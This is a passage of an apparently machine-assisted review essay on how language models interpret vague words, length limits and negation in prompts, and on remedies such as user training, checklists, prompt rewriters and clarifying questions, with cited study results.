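Both models in the TED experiments are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on requests to change qualities of a text such as its formality and reading difficulty. All of the models produced severe side effects. More detailed instructions, or a scale from 1 to 10 in place of vague words, helped only slightly.

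Some of these side effects may also come from how people write. Formal prose is usually harder to read than casual prose, so a human editor who made a letter more formal would probably make it harder to read too. The fairest test is an explicit request for both qualities, such as formal but easy writing, because it rules out the usual combination.

### Probability words, which people also interpret differently

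Words for probability are easier to compare between people and models than "witty" is, because both can translate them into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times per expression and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

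The models' averages followed the same order as people's and were close to them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people gave this word a number near zero and others a number near fifty, so the human average describes hardly anyone, and a model that answers 51 matches one of the two groups. When a user asks for "possible side effects", even a careful human reader would have to guess whether to include the very rare ones.

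For most of the other expressions, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. Petridis and colleagues emphasise the upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but it was only about 2 points larger on average than the bias for positive words, and they treat this difference as suggestive. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" might logically be expected to add up to 100. The models' averages came closer to this than people's, adding up to about 96 compared with only 85.

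Another test checked each model's consistency with itself by giving it a number, asking for a word that fitted, then asking separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, yet Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did worse, at about 28 and 27. TED's most striking results come from versions of these two models, which is a strong reason not to assume that a frontier model shares their failures. But GPT-5.4 nano, a recent small model, did about as badly, so being new doesn't guarantee that a model is consistent.

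These were isolated words, and context can change how a model interprets them. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models gave the same expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the model treated as true. People did this too, but much less.

Users can also misunderstand the reply. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions of certainty, an average of 336 ratings per expression, and used them to interpret answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. If a model used "probably" as people do, its answers marked "probably" should have been right more often than those marked "possibly". The human ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics.

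### Words for how much and how many

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) examined how a model turns degree words into actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the percentage of time. Tabach tested ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", 30 times each with random variation turned off.

The ten words produced only five different median settings. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the strongest words gave 70%. This apparent failure to distinguish between words is partly due to missing information, because the prompt didn't say how much time the architects currently spent on innovation. Nobody can work out "slightly more" without knowing the current amount.

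Tabach also ran a version that supplied the current percentage. When it was 0% or 5%, strong words led to settings about 40 points higher than weak words did. When it was 75%, all ten words produced 80%. A person would probably still expect "drastically" to do more than "slightly" with 25 points left, even though smaller changes make sense near the limit. At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. Weak words always produced a small increase, but several stronger words produced none.

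The study covers one model and doesn't compare it with people. Tabach chose the order of the words, and people may not agree that "significantly" is stronger than "substantially". They would surely agree that "drastically" is stronger than "slightly", so the results at 75% don't depend on the finer ranking.

*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models use quantity words to describe pictures. In most of the languages tested, people used "a few" for the smallest amounts, then "some", "many" and "most" as the amounts grew. The reasoning model o4-mini followed the same order. Models without extended reasoning generally did not, and failed to use "most" for larger proportions than "many". Molmo 2 was an exception in English. A model that uses "most" loosely in its own descriptions may also interpret it loosely in a prompt, but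 the experiment didn't test that.

*VAQUUM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which models and people answered questions such as whether "many" of 500 balls were yellow. The models agreed with people more closely on exact expressions than on vague ones. This is partly expected, because "many", unlike "more than half", has no single correct interpretation.

### When the user gives a number

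A user who isn't sure how a model will interpret "short" can ask for a number of words instead. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese. The score falls as the text gets further from the requested length. When the request is for an exact length, a text 20% too long scores 67 out of 100 and one 20% too short scores 37.

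When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. GPT-4o missed the requested length by 31% on average, and o3-mini, the best model, by 13%. The models did much better when the number was an upper limit, such as "at most 100 words", which a model can satisfy by writing less. They also generally handled short lengths better than long ones.

Zhang and colleagues trace these misses largely to the models' inability to track how many words they have written. Different interpretations of the request don't explain them, because 2,000 words means the same to everyone. An answer that is too long after "keep it short" could have the same cause, even if the model interprets "short" as the user meant it. In that case, rewording the request wouldn't help much.

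### "Not" and the answer it should rule out

The word "not" leaves much less room for reasonable disagreement than "short" or "possible". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so almost any city except Madrid would be a correct answer.

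GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated form of a question in 52% of the cases where it had answered the original correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Current commercial models still fail on ordinary words, even though the negated prompt leaves nothing out.

Few people need to know what isn't the capital of Spain, however, so a helpful listener might assume that "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". The models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, which would fit this explanation. But Yoon and colleagues also found that models often had a favourite answer to negated questions, and were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it was that favourite. This fits less well, because simply ignoring a typing error wouldn't produce that pattern.

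Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of the open models and offer a different explanation. When "not" appears, parts of the model reduce the support for "Madrid" while others increase the support for a favoured alternative such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the reduction may be too small to change the model's answer. Earlier psychological research suggests that people instead recall the original answer and use it to decide what to exclude, so knowing it well should help them.

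*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports similar evidence from open models, which produced statements such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The negation still weakened these models' preference for the wrong answer. Switching off certain internal components largely restored the expected preference, so the models had registered the negation but other processes had outweighed it.

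*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes between a model registering a negation and obeying a prohibition. A prohibited word can become less likely and still appear. The "Do not say ABC" instructions in the cooking study may have failed in this way, with "not" making the phrase less likely but not by enough to keep it out of the reply.

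## Training users, rewriting their prompts and having models ask questions

Trying to repair a failing prompt is also a rough test of why it failed. Suggesting terms should help users who lack vocabulary, and checklists or questions should help users who leave out information. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should help if the model responds unreliably to ordinary words.

This reasoning is weak when a remedy changes several things at once. Suppose the tennis club gives its secretary a form with the line "Field to deduplicate by (for example, email address)". The secretary's answer supplies a fact the model needs, but the form also adds the word "deduplicate" to the prompt. If the list comes out right, either change could be the reason. A remedy can also fail because people don't use it. Most of the PowerPoint and Excel users ignored SoftAIBot's suggestions, so their results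 are little evidence of whether the suggestions were good.

Lucchetti and colleagues came closest to testing vocabulary alone. They corrected the terms for one concept at a time in students' prompts, which seldom raised the pass rate by much. Most other remedies change terms, facts and phrasing together.

### Teaching people to state requirements

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 30 people who had little or no background in language technology. The trial compared training in how to state requirements, meaning conditions that the output must meet, with a standard lesson in prompting.

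In the tests before and after training, participants saw a working game or examples of a chatbot's conversations and had to write a prompt that would reproduce the game or chatbot. The researchers had a list of requirements for each. A participant's score was the average of the percentage of requirements that the prompt described correctly and the percentage of intended features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

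Both groups trained for 40 minutes on a version of Tetris and an email proofreader. The standard group watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial and then practised with ChatGPT. The requirements group worked with a tutoring chatbot that compared their descriptions with the researchers' list. If a learner forgot the game's title, the tutor might ask what was at the top of the board. If a learner wrote only that keys move the pieces, the tutor might display a game in which pieces could move upwards. When a learner got a requirement right, the tutor showed an expert's wording of it.

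The requirements group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the standard group's rose by only 0.7 points from 24.8%. The gain was larger for the requirements in the prompt (25.4 points) than for the features in the output (12.7 points). The output gain better indicates how much a user would benefit, because the tutor had coached people directly on the requirements in their prompts.

After the requirements training, participants left out an average of 3.2 requirements, down from 5.6. The average number of inaccurate or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. This fits the view that missing information was the main problem. Across the trial, prompts with more omissions tended to produce worse output (a correlation of −0.49), whereas inaccurate requirements had almost no relationship with quality (0.05). Ma and colleagues take this to mean that models can correct a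 user's inaccuracies but struggle to fill in missing requirements. However, participants made so few inaccurate statements that any effect on quality would have been hard to detect.

The training may also have taught some vocabulary, since learners saw experts' wordings. But the tests used different games and chatbots, so terms specific to Tetris would have been of limited use. Effort is a more likely rival explanation. The requirements group spent 19 minutes on the final test and wrote prompts averaging 796 characters, compared with 14 minutes and 458 characters for the standard group. Some participants may have been able to describe more all along but hadn't realised it was worth the trouble.

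The two groups also revised their prompts differently. At the end of the trial, participants could try one prompt in ChatGPT and improve it. In the standard group, 13 of 15 left the prompt unchanged or made only superficial edits to wording or grammar, much like the programming students who kept rephrasing. In the requirements group, eight of 15 meaningfully changed the requirements, but only five of those eight fully succeeded.

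It isn't clear that the focus on requirements made the difference, because only the group taught that way received feedback based on a list of correct answers. Ma and colleagues suspect that this feedback was the key to success. The other group practised with ChatGPT and saw only its unpredictable output, and their early prompts were often too poor for that output to show what needed fixing. A standard lesson with equally good feedback might have worked better than the one in the trial.

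The test also measured how well people could describe something in front of them. They didn't have to decide what they wanted, which is a large part of the difficulty in designing a chatbot or planning a holiday. Even so, the best score after training was 63%, whereas experts had scored 100% in a pilot.

When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model, the requirements group's gain grew to 23 points and the standard group's to 2. The newer model was better at carrying out what people had written, so complete prompts helped more, and the training was still needed.

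### A 45-minute lesson

A shorter lesson had a smaller and less certain effect. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, analysed the results of 55 engineering students, most of whom weren't taking a programming course. The researchers randomly assigned 15 class sessions to a 45-minute lesson on either prompting or code tracing (working out step by step what a program does). Before and after the lesson, students solved eight problems. In each, they saw example inputs and outputs and wrote a prompt for a function that would produce those outputs from those inputs.

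Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the prompting group and 1.1 points in the code-tracing group. In the study's statistical model, the lesson's estimated effect was about 0.76 of a problem out of eight (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 1.53). This result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The lesson probably helped, but the study was too small to show by how much.

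Part of the gain may be due to practice, because the prompting group solved three problems in the test's format during the lesson and the code-tracing group solved none. Tran designed the curriculum and taught every session, which could also have influenced the results.

The students' confidence rose more clearly than their performance. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence in using models for programming rose by about 3.5 points in the prompting group and about 2.2 in the other group, even though the second group had learned nothing about prompting and solved hardly any more problems than before. Asking people whether a lesson helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

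The lesson doesn't separate the possible causes of failure very well. It gave students a template with spaces for the function's input, its output, how one becomes the other, and an example. Filling in the template supplies information, but students may also have learned terms from the lesson, which covered common data operations such as filtering a list and reducing it to a single value. A student can also copy the example straight from the screen, and the model may then infer a rule the student never managed to describe. Tran and colleagues have not yet analysed the students' prompts, which could show whether this happened.

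### Checklists and the facts they add

Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared three ways of making a request to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A raw prompt was short and basic. A checklist prompt added a role or rules, some context and a format for the answer. In the third condition, the model had to ask clarifying questions before it started work. These are the average scores, out of 8, for eight tasks of four types:

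| Task | Raw prompt | Clarifying questions | Checklist prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 6.00 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Explaining | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.33 |
| Planning | 5.50 | 6.50 | 7.17 |
| Coding | 4.67 | 5.50 | 7.83 |
| All tasks | 5.67 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

Ghosh and two other people each operated one of the three systems, and no outside non-experts took part. The study also had no independent raters who didn't know which prompt had produced an answer.

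The checklist prompts also contained far more information than a checklist would normally draw out. The raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input". The checklist version was a request for a Python program to test whether a piece of text is a palindrome (reads the same backwards), ignoring spaces and capitalization. It added the objective itself, along with the technical terms "string" and "palindrome". Similarly, "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a seven-day trip for two adults with a budget of about \$2,500, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving.

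The comparison therefore shows that a specific request gets a better answer than a vague one, but not that a novice given the checklist would write the specific request. The novice might fill in the role and the format, which the model could often have guessed, and still not mention the budget.

Coding accounts for much of the checklist's lead over clarifying questions. Without coding, the lead falls from 0.83 to 0.33 points, with averages of 6.00 for raw prompts, 7.39 for checklists and 7.06 for questions. The checklist had no lead for summaries.

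A very thorough checklist can cause problems because models handle long lists of requirements less reliably than short ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's success rate for an instruction to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3% when the prompt contained many other requirements. Someone filling in a form should probably leave out anything the model does well by default, but a non-expert can't easily tell what that is.

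### How a rewriter guesses wrong

Some products pass the user's prompt through a second model or a set of rules that rewrites it. If the rewriter changed only the wording, better output would suggest brittle grounding, meaning that the model's interpretation depends too much on phrasing. In practice, rewriters also add instructions based on guesses about what the user wants.

Ma and colleagues tested this by running participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that adds roles, structure and advice to work step by step. The tool improved scores overall and, on average, added 0.5 missing requirements and corrected 0.3 inaccurate ones per participant. With the tool, the standard group's gain rose to 7.3 points, still well below the 19.1 points the requirements group gained without it.

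Prompt Maker could supply requirements that most people would want. For example, it added a message for a drawn game, which GPT-4o did not include unless the prompt specified it. But in 51 cases where the user had left out the instruction to cross out the winning squares, Prompt Maker never added it. Nothing about the game implies that requirement, so Prompt Maker had no way to infer it.

The tool also changed things that users had stated. Five participants asked for a list labelled A, B and C, and the tool changed it to a numbered list for four of them. Two others described their game as "interactive". The tool treated this as a request for a web application and added an instruction to use Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. A web application is much harder to get right, and the resulting code worked poorly.

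The "interactive" case shows how rewriting can make an unclear request worse. The original prompt didn't say where the game should run, so the model could have chosen a simple version that runs on the player's computer. The rewriter guessed that the user wanted a website and turned that guess into a firm instruction. The model that received the new prompt couldn't tell that the user had never asked for a website.

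### What users learn that a rewriter doesn't

The largest test of automatic rewriting concerns images. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,893 people's attempts to reproduce a picture in December 2023. Each participant had at least ten tries with DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompt first. The participants didn't know which version they had. A program scored how closely each image resembled the target.

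People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. To find out how much of this was due to their prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. If $Q(m, p)$ is the average similarity when model $m$ receives the prompts $p$, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the prompts of the two groups, then the total improvement is

$$Q(3, p_3) - Q(2, p_2) = \underbrace{Q(3, p_2) - Q(2, p_2)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(3, p_3) - Q(3, p_2)}_{\text{adapted prompts}}$$

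The better model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the adapted prompts for 49%. People at all skill levels adapted their prompts by trial and error, without being taught.

Rewriting by GPT-4 eliminated 58% of the improvement, probably because participants could see the target picture and GPT-4 had only their prompts. If the target shows a plain red chair and the user types "a red chair", GPT-4 might add warm evening light and a wooden floor, which could make the picture more attractive but less like the target. Hidden rewriting could also have made it harder to learn from trial and error, since participants couldn't tell which words had produced the image.

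This result may not carry over to text. The experiment penalised every addition that didn't match the target, but someone who wants any pleasant picture of a chair might be glad of the evening light. Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning, with the target beside their attempts and a bonus for the best fifth of participants. The cause of the 49% is also unclear, because people may have added details or found words to which DALL-E 3 responded better.

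For text, Yang and colleagues found that two existing optimizers, which rewrite prompts automatically, gave inconsistent results with Llama-3.3-70B. OpenAI's optimizer made prompts for a travel adviser about four times as long, but average accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.8%. Two optimizers that the researchers designed improved accuracy by 4.8% on average, but they measured outputs against the full list of requirements, including any that the prompt didn't mention. They are useful to a developer who has such a list and wants to know how best to present it, but a user with an unstated objective doesn't have that list.

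Users who learn which requirements they can leave unstated may also have to relearn this when developers update the model. After updates, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When prompts didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce it after one update within 2024.

### How seldom models have asked

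A clarifying question avoids the rewriter's main weakness, because the user supplies the answer. Earlier chat models rarely asked one. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared people's turns in recorded conversations with GPT-3.5's turns in simulations of the same conversations. In conversations between teachers and students, GPT-3.5 asked for clarification 84.8% less often than people did, and its agreement with them on when to ask was close to chance. In a set of emotional-support conversations, GPT-4 also checked and followed up significantly less than people did.

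Teachers set a high standard because asking questions is part of their job, but evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of people's conversations with models and found that users did most of the conversational grounding. Models asked for clarification significantly less often than users had to repair a misunderstanding. In a comparison set of conversations between people, repairs made up only 3% of actions and reformulated requests 4%.

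The models produced more acknowledgements than people do, which can give a false impression of understanding. When a model opens with "Great, I see what you need", the user has a reason not to check how it interpreted the request.

A low rate of questions doesn't show how many repairs a question would have prevented, since some users were presumably correcting mistakes in answers to clear requests. Predicting when a question is worth asking would be more useful, and *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* also describes models trained to forecast from the user's first message whether such trouble will follow.

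Newer models do ask questions in at least some settings, including the medical tests of July 2026, though often while already giving advice.

### What questions cost, and what they miss

Ghosh's 2026 comparison gives some idea of how much clarifying questions lengthen a conversation. Requests with clarifying questions took an average of 1.96 turns (a turn is one user message and one reply), compared with 1.00 for the other two conditions. The figure for raw prompts is too low, as Ghosh acknowledges, because the operators did not revise prompts that had produced weak answers. A real user who received a poor holiday plan would also need at least one more turn.

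Raw prompts also led to long answers, using an average of 962 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 937 when the model asked questions and 683 for checklist prompts. In one coding task, Grok and Claude each wrote more than 4,600 tokens in reply to a five-word raw prompt. Answering a question first may therefore save the user some reading, although neither turns nor tokens measure how long people spend thinking about their answers.

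The benefit depended on the system:

| Average score out of 8 | Raw prompt | Clarifying questions | Checklist prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.62 | 7.12 | 7.88 |
| Claude | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.25 |
| Grok | 5.38 | 5.50 | 7.38 |

Grok's questions were often relevant, but some of its final answers strayed from the task. As in the emergency triage studies, a system that asked good questions did not always use the answers well. Each system was tested on only eight tasks, so these differences could change in a larger study.

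Ghosh instructed each model to ask exactly three questions and wait for the answers. The study therefore tests whether answers to questions help, but not whether a model would ask at the right moment. Many people would be annoyed by three questions before a model summarised one paragraph, even if the summary improved.

Ma and colleagues expect that a model would soon become tedious if it questioned every vague instruction. They also point out that even well-timed questions would miss some requirements. A model can ask about "interactive" because the word is visibly unclear, but a request for a game of Connect Four doesn't show that the user wants Xs and Os instead of the usual round pieces. The model has a sensible default and so no reason to ask, and the user may not think to mention the difference until the game appears with round pieces.

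### When the facts arrive one message at a time

Asking questions also spreads the user's information over several messages, which models have had trouble with. In the main experiment of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, researchers split complete instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. They simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

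One instruction was a problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting later. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

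Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the pieces arrived separately. When the models received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, performance stayed at 95.1% of its original level. Rewording the instructions to split them therefore did little harm, except to a few smaller models, which lost between 8% and 14%. The facts and most of the wording were the same in both conditions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most tests of remedies.

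The models could often still solve the tasks, but much less reliably. The gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then keep building on their first answer even after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. The two reasoning models did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

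Repeating the facts helped only partly, as these average scores for four kinds of task show:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

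Restating the whole task at the end recovered only about half of the loss, presumably because the earlier wrong answers, still in the conversation, continued to influence the model. Someone who has explained a task bit by bit may do better to start a new conversation and put all the facts into one prompt.

This loss came from how the models combined what they had received, not from any of the three usual causes. By the end of a full conversation, the simulated user had left nothing out, and the same plain words worked when the models received them all at once. The more recent study of triage conversations found a similar weakness, so newer models have not clearly overcome it.

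The experiment may still understate how well models do when they ask before answering. The researchers did not encourage the models to ask, and a model that asked three good questions at once would have received at most one piece of information in reply. A real user could answer all three in a single message. If the model also waited for those answers before making its first attempt, it would have no early mistake to build on.
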